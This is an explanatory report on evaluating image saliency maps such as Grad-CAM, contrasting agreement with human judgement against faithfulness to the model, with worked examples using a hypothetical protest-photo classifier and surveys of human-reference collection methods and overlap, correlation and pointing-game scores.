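# Checking image saliency maps against human judgement

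## What a saliency map claims and what people can check

A saliency map is a heat map that scores how much each region of an image contributed to a classifier's output. An algorithm called an explanation method computes the scores from the trained classifier, and the map usually shows high scores in red and low ones in blue. People use these maps to check whether a classifier responds to the part of the image that should matter, such as the lesion in a breast scan or the pedestrian in a street scene.

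Many researchers judge a saliency map by comparing it with human judgement. Some look at a handful of maps and decide whether they make sense. Others collect a human reference, a record of which parts of the image people consider relevant or where they look, and compute how well the map matches it. Both methods show how closely the map resembles human judgement, but whether it accurately shows what the classifier used is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse because the same highlighted region seems to be evidence for both.

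### From photograph to heat map

An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a score for each label it has learned. A final step called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. A classifier with the labels "protest" and "no protest" might return 0.93 and 0.07 for a news photograph, but these numbers don't identify any part of the image.

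Information about position is found further inside the network. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter's responses form a grid of numbers called a feature map. Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and filters in late layers respond to parts of objects. In many networks, the last few layers then mix information from all positions. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the explanation method of that name, therefore takes the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and position. In VGG-16, a standard network of the time, that layer's feature maps are 14 by 14 grids.

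Grad-CAM works in two steps. Write $y^c$ for the score of label $c$ before softmax, $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid. The first step gives each feature map a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The second step adds up the weighted feature maps and discards negative totals:

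$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The derivative in the first formula is the rate at which the "protest" score changes as one cell of one feature map increases. Averaging over the grid gives each feature map a single weight, which is positive if more of that feature raises the score. Suppose one feature map responds to lettering and has a weight of 0.4, while another responds to foliage and has a weight of −0.3. A cell over a placard, with a lettering value of 5 and no foliage, comes to 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 and shows up red. A cell over a tree, with a foliage value of 4 and no lettering, comes to −0.3 × 4 = −1.2. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the tree stays blue. Selvaraju and colleagues added this step to show only the regions that raise the label's score. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted other objects too.

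Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph. This gives the red patch its smooth outline and makes the underlying measurement look much finer than it is. Each map is also specific to one label, so the same photograph yields a different map for "no protest". The map is an approximation because it uses a derivative, which describes the effect of a tiny change, while most people who look at the map want to know what would happen if the placards were absent.

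Grad-CAM is ten years old and still in use. Researchers have adapted it to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, by treating the patches as the cells of the grid. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared explanation methods on a transformer for breast MRI scans and found that Grad-CAM was one of the two strongest at explaining a particular label.

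Vision scientists also use "saliency map" to mean a map that predicts where people will look in an image, which this report calls a "gaze-prediction map" to avoid confusion. Researchers can test a gaze-prediction map with eye-tracking data. It succeeds if viewers' fixations, the pauses in which their eyes rest on one place, fall where it predicted. Grad-CAM doesn't predict where people will look, so if a classifier used a patch of sky that no viewer glances at, the correct saliency map marks the sky. Researchers can apply the same scoring formulas to both kinds of map, but a high score against fixations means success only for the gaze-prediction map.

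### Human agreement and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on language models, gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Both definitions also apply to images. Here, "human agreement" means plausibility in either of the two forms that *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) distinguishes ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). In the broad form, people judge how reasonable an explanation is. In the narrow form, a program computes how similar the explanation is to regions that people have marked. The narrow form takes less effort and is more common.

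Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more to the model's decision than others. Anyone with access to the model can test that claim, for instance by erasing those parts and running the model again. Nobody can confirm it by eye because, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a person who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also expect faithfulness to come in degrees, since an explanation simplifies and therefore loses something. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn".

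The Grad-CAM paper measures both human agreement and faithfulness. For human agreement, Selvaraju and colleagues took a model that answers questions about pictures and compared its maps with records of where people had looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 pairs of question and image, the rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would score zero. For faithfulness, they covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and correlated those changes with the Grad-CAM map. The correlation was 0.254, against 0.168 to 0.220 for three rival methods. Neither correlation is high, and the two can't be compared directly because they come from different models and images. They do show that measuring human agreement requires data on people's behaviour, while faithfulness can be measured from the model's behaviour.

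Papers use different names for a map's agreement with human judgement and its faithfulness to the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) calls them "coherence" and "correctness". *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, lists "plausibility" and "fidelity" as separate criteria for medical devices. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses "fidelity" both for scores based on overlap with outlined objects and for scores based on removing pixels and observing how the model responds. Overlap with an outline measures human agreement, so a reader who sees a fidelity score has to check what the researchers compared with what.

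### Placards or a watermark

Suppose a team of political scientists wants to count protests in news photographs. They hire coders, who follow written instructions to label each photograph as a protest or not, and who mostly go by whether they see placards. The team then trains a classifier on these labels. Most of the protest photographs in the collection came from one news agency, which prints its watermark in the lower corner, and few of the other photographs carry that mark. The watermark therefore predicts the label about as well as the placards do. A feature like this, which goes with the label in the training data but isn't what the label means, is called a shortcut. The classifier will be accurate on other photographs from the same collection whichever feature it has learned to use.

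The team computes a saliency map for the label "protest". If the model used one of the two features and the map shows one of them, there are four possible combinations.

| What the model used | What the map shows | Matches the coders? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placards | Placards | Yes | Yes |
| Watermark | Placards | Yes | No |
| Watermark | Watermark | No | Yes |
| Placards | Watermark | No | No |

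Two of these maps match the coders' judgement, but only one is faithful to the model. The other matches because the model uses the wrong parts of the image and the map wrongly shows it using the parts the coders chose, so the comparison reveals neither error.

Grad-CAM's arithmetic can produce this error. Suppose one feature map in a network responds to any lettering, with a value of 5 over the placards and 2 over the fainter watermark. The later layers weight each grid cell separately, as they can in VGG-16, and after training they use only the corner cell, which contains the watermark. The derivative of the score is then 1 in that cell and 0 in the other 195. Grad-CAM averages these to 1/196 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average, so the placards come out two and a half times as bright as the watermark, although they contributed nothing to the score. HiResCAM, a later variant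 that Poolpol and colleagues tested, avoids this error by multiplying each cell by its own derivative.

The same result can arise in other ways. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any information from the classifier. Such a map could highlight bold lettering on white card simply because the lettering has many edges. Poolpol and colleagues similarly warn that a map of a scan may cover a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way the software prepared the image.

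When a model relies on a watermark and its map highlights the watermark, the map fails the comparison with the coders, but it shows the model's developers what is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. If they had rejected the maps for not matching what a person would point to, they would have missed the problem. Nauta and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. A map that highlights the snow is correct, although it scores badly against an outline of the animal. *SVD-Fusion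 CAM* (2026), which proposes a descendant of Grad-CAM, also reports faithful maps that miss the annotated object because the model relied on the object's surroundings.

The last row of the table looks the same as the third. A map that highlights the watermark may correctly reveal a flawed model, or it may misrepresent a sound one, so a team that judges by the map's appearance could retrain a classifier that had nothing wrong with it. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to score explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) similarly pair right and wrong models with right and wrong explanations. They mark only one of the four cases as leading a person who goes by appearance to the correct conclusion.

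Real models can be less clear-cut than the cases in the table. A classifier may use both the placards and the watermark, in which case a map that shows only the placards is partly faithful. This is one reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

The confirmation risk is the danger of accepting a map because it shows what the viewer expected to see. The political scientists expect placards. If the map shows placards, they are likely to put it in the paper and move on, whereas they would have gone back to the data if it had shown a watermark. Suppose the method shows placards 90% of the time when the model uses placards, and 60% of the time when it uses the watermark. Seeing placards then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 1.5, so a team that started at even odds should now be 60% confident. A team that takes the map for a direct view of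 the model's reasoning will feel close to certain. Adebayo and colleagues, whom Nauta and colleagues quote, warn that a person who reads highlighted edges as an explanation "is at risk of confirmation bias".

### How often researchers rely on human agreement

The best count of how papers evaluate explanation methods covers older work, from 2014 to 2020. Nauta and colleagues collected papers from twelve large computer science conferences and found 312 that introduced an explanation method, for images, text or other data. Of these, 181 (58%) included some quantitative evaluation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports, from the same review, that 68 of the 181 (37.6%) used human agreement, more than used any of the other eleven criteria. Nauta and colleagues call this category coherence, and it is slightly too wide because it also includes agreement between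 different explanation methods.

The figure is too low in another way, because it leaves out the papers that offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable. About a hundred of the 312 papers, a third, did this. They also relied on human agreement, but the researchers themselves were the judges and gave no score. Together, the two groups make up roughly 170 papers, more than half of the total, that appealed in some form to a match with human expectations.

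No general review seems to have repeated the count for later papers. *Position* (2026), a call for firmer foundations in explainability research, still cites the one-in-three figure for anecdotal evidence. Two newer surveys count other things. One, by Dembinsky and colleagues, gathered 362 publications that propose ways to score explanations, 69 of which use human-annotated data. That measures how often researchers invent such scores, so it can't be compared with 68 of 181 to show a trend.

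Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found studies with human participants in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. They did not count comparisons with human annotations. Their figure is best treated as a minimum, because they opened only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation". Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers themselves, found user studies in 22%. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise their share only to 7%.

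In medical imaging, where more recent figures are available, most checks are informal. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reviewed 61 studies, of which 27 assessed their explanations qualitatively and six formally compared them with marked regions such as lesion outlines. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found that only four of 32 studies measured the quality of their maps numerically. The other 28 relied mainly on visual inspection or on comparison with anatomy or expert opinion, or reported no separate evaluation.

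## Choosing and collecting the human reference

The political scientists with the protest classifier have their coders' labels, but those labels don't mark locations in the photographs. To compare a saliency map with the coders' judgement, they need a human reference. Without an eye tracker, they can reuse outlines drawn for another purpose, ask people to mark what matters, have people uncover a blurred image piece by piece, or show people the finished map and ask for a rating. People respond differently to each of these tasks, even for the same photograph, so the choice of reference partly determines whether a map will match.

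### Boxes and outlines from existing datasets

Large image collections such as PASCAL VOC and COCO come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles around each object, or with segmentation masks, which trace its exact outline. These annotations are free to reuse and mark each pixel as inside or outside the object. The people who drew them were asked to locate an object, such as a dog, but not to show which part made it recognisable. An online catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, classifies agreement with such annotations as plausibility, partly because a model may rely on a valid cue that no annotator marked.

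An outline of a dog gives its hind leg the same weight as its face and leaves out the leash. A box also includes any background in its corners. A label that describes a scene, such as "protest", doesn't name a single object to outline. The team would have to decide whether to trace the people, the placards or the whole street, and that decision already assumes which parts of the image matter.

### Asking people to draw what matters

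Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, built a human reference for 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet, another large collection. For each photograph, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, circled the areas that "explain" the target object. Software combined the ten drawings into a graded mask, in which a pixel's value rises with the number of people who included it. Each worker earned $0.40 for twelve images, two of them attention checks, so ten drawings of one photograph cost about 40 cents before fees.

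Mohseni and colleagues tested whether the grading matters by computing Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. They scored each map against the graded mask and again against the plain outline of the animal. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896. Another 200 workers then rated from 1 to 10 "how good" the AI was at explaining the object. Their ratings correlated at 0.428 with the graded-mask scores and at 0.268 with the outline scores.

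The likely reason is that people who mark animals favour the face, and raters want to see the face highlighted too. Scoring against an outline gives a map no extra credit for highlighting it. The graded mask's advantage is modest. By squared correlation, the mask accounts for about 18% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 7% for the outline. Cats and dogs have faces, so the gain might be different for chairs or X-rays.

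Ratings are difficult to use as a reference in any case, because the same study found biases in them. No map received a rating below 3, although several scored under 0.3 against both masks. Most of these maps were for photographs with several animals, and marked only one. Raters also gave lower marks to the blocky maps from LIME, an explanation method that works with patches of the image, than to the smooth maps from Grad-CAM, although the scores against the mask didn't show the same difference. They penalised maps that missed part of the animal more heavily than maps that spilled onto the background.

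That leniency should worry the protest team, because a map that covers both the placards and the watermark has the fault that raters tend to overlook. The graded mask has a different limitation, which is that it leaves out context. Mohseni and colleagues cut away everything outside the animal's exact outline to remove the effect of shaky hands. If several workers had circled a food bowl because it helped them recognise a cat, the finished mask would not show it. A team that wants to know whether people use context should keep the raw drawings.

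### Clicking and unblurring

People who draw regions report what they believe matters, and they may trace the whole object out of habit. Unblurring interfaces give people a task they can't do without seeing the relevant parts of the image.

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed workers a blurred photograph with a question about it, such as how many players are visible, and recorded which regions they sharpened by rubbing them with the mouse. In the first version, workers had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too early. For example, a worker who had uncovered two players might answer "two" and miss a third who was still blurred. In the second version, workers saw the correct answer and sharpened only as much as somebody else would need to answer the question. In the third, they also saw the sharp original. The researchers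 then gave the partly sharpened images to new people, who answered 75.2%, 78.7% and 71.2% of the questions correctly for the three versions, against 80.0% with the fully sharp photograph. They chose the second version, and about 800 workers produced maps for nearly 60,000 pairs of question and image.

Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.136 with human judgement comes from this collection. Different people's maps for the same pair correlate at 0.623 on average. A plain blob at the centre of the image correlates with human maps at 0.458, probably because people tend to ask about whatever is in the middle of a photograph.

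These maps show regions that are sufficient to answer a question but may not be necessary. Das and colleagues point out that if the question is which animal is in the picture, any region that contains the cat is sufficient, however large. Workers who are paid per task have a reason to sharpen little of the image, which keeps the regions small. They also sharpen places that turn out to be irrelevant, and *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) lists this as a source of noise in the data.

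Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, turned the task into a game called ClickMe. Players saw a labelled photograph and painted over the parts most informative for recognising the object, while a neural network tried to identify it from the painted parts alone. Players earned more points the sooner the network succeeded. They were not paid per image, but top scorers won gift cards. In under eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. Two players' maps of the same image correlated at 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different images.

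Linsley and colleagues also checked that the painted parts are useful to people. They flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 participants, who had about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. Participants reached their best performance once they saw the top 40% of the painted region, which was 6% of the image. Participants needed the whole picture to do as well when the pictures were revealed using maps of where people had moved a mouse while looking around freely. ClickMe maps leave out most of the context, though. Players painted the faces of animals, even of snakes, and the engines, cockpits and wheels of vehicles. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) describes the same preference for the front of the object. Researchers have since used these maps to train classifiers as well as to check them.

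Other interfaces are meant to replace an eye tracker. In *BubbleView*, Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues (2017) show a blurred image and record clicks, each of which reveals a small circle of the image. Deciding where to click takes longer than moving one's eyes, so they describe the result as a map of importance and recommend the interface for defined tasks, such as describing a chart. CodeCharts shows a sharp image for a few seconds, then a grid of three-character codes for 0.4 seconds, and viewers type the code that appeared where they were looking. This gives one point per person, so each image needs about 50 people.

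In *TurkEyes*, Newman, McNamara and colleagues (2020) compared these two interfaces with ZoomMaps, which records what people enlarge on a phone, and ImportAnnots, in which people paint over whatever they consider important. They used 35 photographs that already had eye-tracking data. They set the human ceiling, the score that people reach against each other, at 0.86, the correlation between two halves of the eye-tracked viewers.

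| Interface | Correlation with eye movements | Share of human ceiling | People per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeCharts | 0.76 | 88% | 50 | $1.25–2.00 |
| BubbleView | 0.62 | 72% | 15 | $0.45 |
| ZoomMaps | 0.59 | 69% | 20 | $0.72 |
| ImportAnnots | 0.51 | 59% | 30 | $2.55–3.00 |

CodeCharts is clearly the closest substitute for an eye tracker, but the exact percentages are less reliable. A second measure, based on the heat at the points where viewers' eyes rested, gives shares of 83%, 65%, 57% and 50%. The tasks also differed, since people looked around freely in CodeCharts and BubbleView but expected a memory test in ZoomMaps.

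A task's low position in this table doesn't matter if the aim is to find out what people consider important. Newman and colleagues found that CodeCharts and ImportAnnots maps of natural photographs correlate at only 0.413, because people look at some things that matter little and skip others that matter a lot. A saliency map scores contributions to a label, so ImportAnnots is arguably the better match for it, despite coming last. However, none of the four tasks asked people to label the photographs, and the protest team's coders may look at an image differently when they have to label it.

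### Rating the finished map

The last option is to show people the map and ask them to rate it, usually on a five- or ten-point scale. Mohseni and colleagues paid only $0.20 for a set of 14 ratings, but each rating applies to one map. A new explanation method therefore needs new ratings, whereas a set of drawn regions can be reused for any number of maps. A low rating also doesn't show which part of the map was wrong. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) argues that when a map fits an object only partly, people's judgements are likely to depend on how the software draws the map.

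In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (AAAI 2026), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues tried to replace human raters with a trained model. For their system, PASTA, 24 people gave 633,000 ratings to about 21,100 explanations from 20 methods, some of which list concepts instead of producing heat maps. Five people answered six questions about each explanation. The first was whether the explanation is "consistent with how I would explain the predicted class", and the second was whether the rater can trust it. The others were about how clear the explanation is, whether a wide audience would understand it, and how much it changes when the image changes.

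To score a new saliency map, PASTA overlays it on the photograph and feeds the result to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. A smaller network uses these numbers and the predicted label to predict the raters' most common answer. For images and explanation methods that weren't in the training data, its predictions for the first question correlated at about 0.50 with the actual answers. A single rater's answers correlated at 0.84, but this figure is somewhat inflated because each rater's own vote helps determine the most common answer. For the question about clarity, the figures were about 0.25 and 0.72.

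PASTA's score is therefore a rough estimate of how much these 24 people would approve of a map. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, they were all based in India and their average age was under 25. The score can't measure faithfulness, because the network, like the raters, has only the photograph, the explanation and the label. In the preprint, the correlations between the ratings and four measures of faithfulness lie between −0.07 and 0.11. The raters also gave almost the same average mark for agreement with their own explanation (2.83) as for trust (2.82), which suggests that they trusted a map when it showed what they would have pointed to.

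Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried using PASTA's score to produce maps by adding it to RISE, an explanation method that hides random parts of an image and measures how the classifier's output changes. When PASTA's score alone determined the map, the score for one photograph rose from 4.13 to 4.32, while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. In a second photograph, faithfulness hardly changed. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but the first shows that a map can become less faithful as it becomes more pleasing.

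Ratings aren't a substitute for drawn regions either. Fifteen of the raters also drew boxes around the parts of the image they thought supported the label. According to the preprint, their ratings of saliency maps showed no clear relation to how much of the heat fell inside those boxes.

### Matching the coders' question to the map's

Even careful people can produce the wrong reference if they answer a different question from the one the map addresses. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and the broader "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu, but it doesn't help explain why the animal is a dog and not a cat. The paper's experiments test maps on classifiers, without human participants, so they don't show how often viewers confuse these questions. The arithmetic of Grad-CAM does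 show how much the answer can change with the question.

Suppose the protest team's classifier also has the label "street festival". One feature map responds to crowds and has a weight of 0.5 for both labels. Another responds to lettering and has a weight of 0.4 for "protest" and −0.1 for "street festival". In the ordinary map for "protest", a cell over the crowd with a crowd value of 4 and no lettering scores 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. A cell over a placard with a lettering value of 5 and no crowd scores 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, so the two cells appear equally red.

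The team can apply Grad-CAM to the difference between the two scores to ask "why protest and not street festival?". Each weight becomes the difference between the two labels' weights, which is 0 for crowds and 0.5 for lettering. The crowd drops to zero and the placard rises to 2.5. Coders who had to choose between the two labels would probably circle only the placards. The ordinary map would look half wrong compared with their drawings, although it is a correct answer to "why protest?".

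Coders who mark each photograph as a protest or not are also comparing it with the others in the collection. A crowd is enough to distinguish a protest from landscapes, but coders need the placards to distinguish it from concerts and football matches. The instructions for drawing regions should therefore specify what protests are being compared with, and the team should compute the saliency map for the same pair of labels.

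### Choosing by purpose

Researchers should first write down the claim the comparison is meant to support, then collect a human reference using instructions that match that claim exactly.

- If the claim is that the map falls on the object, existing boxes or outlines are enough.
- If it is that the map marks what people consider relevant, several people should draw regions before they see any map.
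- If it is that the map marks what people need in order to recognise something, an unblurring task is the better choice.
- If it is that the map marks where people look, CodeCharts is the best of the cheap substitutes, and an eye tracker is better still.
- If it is that people find the map convincing, ask them for ratings.
- If it is that the map shows what the model used, no human reference will do, and the team has to test the map against the model.

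The protest team wants to know whether the map marks the parts of an image that the team's coders use to label it. The team should ask several coders, ten if it follows Mohseni and colleagues, to circle whatever made them choose "protest" over the alternative, and keep everything they circle, including the background.

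## Scoring the match between a map and a human reference

The protest team needs a score for how well a saliency map matches the regions the coders circled. Several scores are in common use, and they disagree often enough that the choice of score can determine which explanation method looks best. Any score also needs a baseline, because a map that highlights the middle of every photograph, regardless of content, can match human judgement surprisingly well.

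### Overlap between two regions

In one example, a photograph is divided into a 10 × 10 grid, and the coders' region, $H$, covers 20 cells. A saliency map gives the hottest 20 cells a value of 2, the next 20 a value of 1 and the other 60 a value of 0. $H$ contains ten cells with a value of 2, eight with a value of 1 and two with a value of 0.

To compare regions, the team picks a threshold and keeps the cells above it as a set, $S$. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, compute three scores from the two sets:

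$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H\cap S|}{|H\cup S|} \qquad \text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|H\cap S|}{|H|} \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|H\cap S|}{|S|}$$

IoU, short for intersection over union, divides the number of cells the regions share by the number that at least one of them contains. Only identical regions score 1. Ground truth coverage is the share of the human region that the map found, and saliency coverage is the share of the map's region that people also marked. A fourth score, Dice, divides the shared cells by the average size of the two regions:

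$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|H\cap S|}{|H|+|S|}$$

| Region $S$ | Cells shared with $H$ | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's hottest 20 cells | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Map's hottest 40 cells | 18 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 20 random cells (average) | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fixed central blob of 20 cells | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
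| The whole photograph | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The first two rows describe the same map. Lowering the threshold raises IoU from 0.33 to 0.43 and Dice from 0.50 to 0.60. Researchers use both kinds of threshold. Boggust and colleagues cut some of their maps at one standard deviation above the mean, which is 1.4 on this grid and keeps the hottest 20 cells. Papers on object localisation often cut at 20% of the map's maximum, which is 0.4 here and keeps 40 cells.

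Dice is always higher than IoU unless both are 0 or 1, so a paper that reports Dice can look better than one that reports IoU for identical results. Both scores rank any two maps for a single photograph in the same order, because Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). However, their averages over many photographs can rank methods differently. A method with IoUs of 0.50 and 0.50 on two photographs has a lower mean IoU than one with 0.10 and 0.92 (0.50 against 0.51), but a higher mean Dice (0.67 against 0.57).

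The two coverage scores show how a map with a low IoU differs from the human reference. Boggust and colleagues found high saliency coverage and low ground truth coverage where a map marked only part of the object, such as a dog's face, and the reverse where a map marked a taxi and the street around it. All the scores were zero for a locomotive whose map marked only the train tracks. For the protest team, a map that covers all the placards and the watermark would have perfect ground truth coverage, but its lower saliency coverage would reveal the kind of extra marked area that Mohseni and colleagues' raters tended to overlook.

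Thresholds can distort results across a whole field. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) examined research that uses classifiers' heat maps to find objects. Published scores on a set of bird photographs had risen from 49.4% for CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, to 62.3% for a later method. Choe and colleagues retested CAM and five successors on three datasets, giving each method the same tuning data and using scores that don't depend on a preset threshold. CAM had the best average, 64.5, and its successors scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower. Some successors had simply spread the heat more widely, which raises the score at a fixed threshold but not at the map's best threshold. Earlier papers had also mixed classification accuracy into the score and tuned their methods on different amounts of labelled data.

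When outlines are available, Choe and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using pixel average precision. With $P_l$ for saliency coverage and $R_l$ for ground truth coverage at threshold $l$, and the thresholds running from high to low, it is:

$$\text{PxAP} = \sum_l P_l\,(R_l - R_{l-1})$$

Each step measures how much of the map's region lies on the object as the region grows to cover more of it. The grid map scores 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.45. A random map scores about 0.20, the share of the photograph that the coders circled.

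### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced a score that ignores everything except the map's hottest point. If that point lies on the object, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Zhang and colleagues compute this score for each object category and average the results. A map can count as a hit by marking only one spot on a placard, so the score suits a claim about the most important feature but not one about everything the coders circled. An otherwise good map counts as a miss if its highest point is a stray peak in the corner.

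They also counted a hit if the point fell within 15 pixels of the object, because some of the maps they tested were only seven cells across, too coarse to locate a point precisely. This margin makes a hit more likely for every map, including useless ones. If the coders' 20 cells form a 4 × 5 block away from the edge, a margin of one cell enlarges the target to 6 × 7, and a random point's chance of a hit rises from 20% to 42%.

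In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan recommend using IoU and the pointing game together, because IoU penalizes a map that covers only part of the object but is less sensitive to stray peaks. The two scores can give very different impressions of the same maps. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the maps' average IoU with the digit was 0.294, while the most salient pixel fell on the digit in 69.9% of images.

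### Scores that use every value

Cutting a map at a threshold throws away its gradations, and the ten coders' drawings have gradations too, since some cells have more votes than others. Correlation keeps both. Write $M$ for the map's values and $G$ for the graded human reference:

$$\text{CC} = \frac{\text{cov}(M, G)}{\sigma(M)\,\sigma(G)}$$

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two maps tend to be high in the same cells, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The score runs from −1 to 1, with zero for a map unrelated to the reference. It counts missing and surplus heat equally. If the coders' region is a 0-or-1 mask, its covariance with the grid map is 0.16. The standard deviations are 0.8 for the grid map and 0.4 for the mask, so the correlation is 0.16 / (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.50.

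Adding a constant to the map's values or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, but a nonlinear change of contrast does. If the software squared the values to make the hot areas stand out, the correlation would drop to 0.45, although the order of the cells would stay the same. Rank correlation, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for Grad-CAM, avoids this by comparing only the order.

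Eye-tracking data come as separate points. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compare eight scores for gaze-prediction maps, four of which work directly on fixations. One of the four, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), is the average standardised value of the map at the $N$ places $x_i$ where people looked:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{M(x_i) - \mu(M)}{\sigma(M)}$$

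The grid map has a mean $\mu$ of 0.6, and its three values standardize to 1.75, 0.5 and −0.75. If viewers fixated each of the 20 cells in the coders' region once, NSS would be (10 × 1.75 + 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.75) / 20 = 1.0, meaning the fixated cells would average one standard deviation above the map's mean. A score of zero is chance level, and there is no fixed maximum. A map with heat scattered everywhere scores lower because the fixated places stand out less.

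The area under the curve (AUC) comes from a graph that plots, for every threshold, the share of fixations above the threshold against the share of other pixels above it. It has a simpler meaning as well. Pick a fixated place $a$ and an unfixated place $b$ at random, and AUC is the probability that the map is hotter at $a$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(M(a) > M(b)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(M(a) = M(b)\big)$$

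The grid map has an AUC of 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the values, so squaring the map doesn't change the score. Bylinskii and colleagues show that AUC also penalises faint heat in the wrong places only lightly, as long as the fixated places are hotter. A diffuse map can therefore still have a high AUC.

### Chance level and human ceiling

In the table of overlaps, the saliency map matches the human reference less closely than a central blob drawn without looking at the photograph or the classifier. The blob has an IoU of 0.43, while the map's hottest 20 cells score 0.33. Random cells score 0.11, so a team that compared the map only with them would report that it did three times as well as chance.

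Published comparisons show that a centre baseline can outscore some saliency methods. In Zhang and colleagues' pointing game tests on PASCAL VOC, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a label's score backwards through the network, scored 68.1% with one of their classifiers. On COCO, whose photographs are more crowded, the centre scored only 27.7%, so 50% would be a poor score on PASCAL VOC but a good one on COCO. In Choe and colleagues' tests on OpenImages, a centred blob had an average precision of 46.7, compared with 60.5 for CAM and 44.9 for one version of SmoothGrad, which averages a classifier's derivatives over noisy copies of the image.

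A report on a saliency map therefore needs chance levels from more than one kind of uninformative map. Random cells show what a map would score with no pattern. A central blob shows how much of the match comes from where photographers put their subjects. An edge detector shows how much comes from outlines and lettering, which are visible without a classifier. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) included an edge detector when they tested faithfulness scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, and it ranked first on one score, ahead of four explanation methods. That score measures how slowly a classifier loses confidence as software replaces pixels, starting with the least relevant. Edge detectors mark plain areas as irrelevant, and replacing those areas removes little information. An edge detector may also score well against human regions, since people tend to circle objects and objects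 have edges.

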